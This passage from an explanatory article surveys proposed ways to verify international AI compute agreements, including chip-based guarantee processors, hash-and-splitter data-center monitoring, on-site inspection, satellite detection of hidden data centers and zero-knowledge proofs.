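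Cankaya's main precedent is nuclear arms control. Researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One review Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. If governments apply that standard to AI, few will accept a guarantee processor made by a rival or a rival's ally.

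Governments tolerate a lot of foreign hardware. Chinese companies have trained important models on NVIDIA's chips despite their government's warnings. But a state can use a foreign chip for commercial work without relying on the chip's reports about a rival for its security. Cankaya's argument is strongest for agreements in which undetected cheating could bring a military advantage.

### Verification that relies less on the chip

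In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues proposed a design in which each government trusts only its own computers and uses simple optical parts to control what information reaches them. Devices on a data center's outside connections compute hashes of everything entering and leaving. A splitter, which divides a beam of light without processing it, lets the operator see every hash that goes to the inspecting government, so the operator can confirm that the inspector is receiving nothing else.

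The operator keeps the original data. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility that reruns the work. Any work the operator cannot account for would be evidence of cheating. The researchers estimate that storing a year of data for a site with 100,000 Hopper GPUs would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center, and they consider that estimate pessimistic.

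The method tries to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the building unnoticed, but it does not directly prevent the work itself. It requires guards or cameras to make sure there are no other connections. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) warns that the devices have to intercept nearly all communication to be effective.

Inspectors do not have to catch every violation if the cheating must go on for a long time. If the checks had a 5% chance of exposing a hidden training run each day, they would have a 99% chance of exposing it within 90 days, assuming the daily chances were independent. With a 1% daily chance, the figure would be 60%. Detection helps only against a government that wants to stay in the agreement, and a government that found a discrepancy would still have to decide whether cheating or a malfunction had caused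 it.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, published in July, classify the methods in eight proposals for international agreements. Several of the methods depend much less on the honesty of the AI chip:

- Inspectors can work at the site and use tamper-proof cameras to watch the equipment.
- Instruments outside the chips can measure their power use and network traffic.
- Inspectors can rerun declared work to check that it produces the declared results.
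- If doubts remain, the operator can switch the chips off while inspectors confirm that they stay off.

Switching off the power is the most reliable of these, because a chip can't run without electricity, whatever is inside it. It is also the most expensive for the owner, so governments would want the other methods to work well enough to avoid it. All four require a country to let inspectors or their equipment into its data centers, and flexHEG was partly meant to make that access unnecessary.

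Koopmanschap and Barten are more worried about data centers that inspectors do not know exist. They report that satellites can reliably find sites using more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but identified the buildings housing only 15% of the total. A guarantee processor would not solve this problem either, since a government could hide older chips that lack one.

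Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need to trust either side's hardware, because they can show that a computation followed a rule without revealing the data. However, according to IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, they require far too much computation to be used for AI at present. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a more practical combination of simple verification devices in ordinary data centers and one special data center that all parties have verified. It estimates that governments could have such a system within a few years if they made a serious effort. Both sides would still need to trust the computers in the special data center, but guarding one building together and comparing results from their own machines would be much easier than verifying millions of chips.
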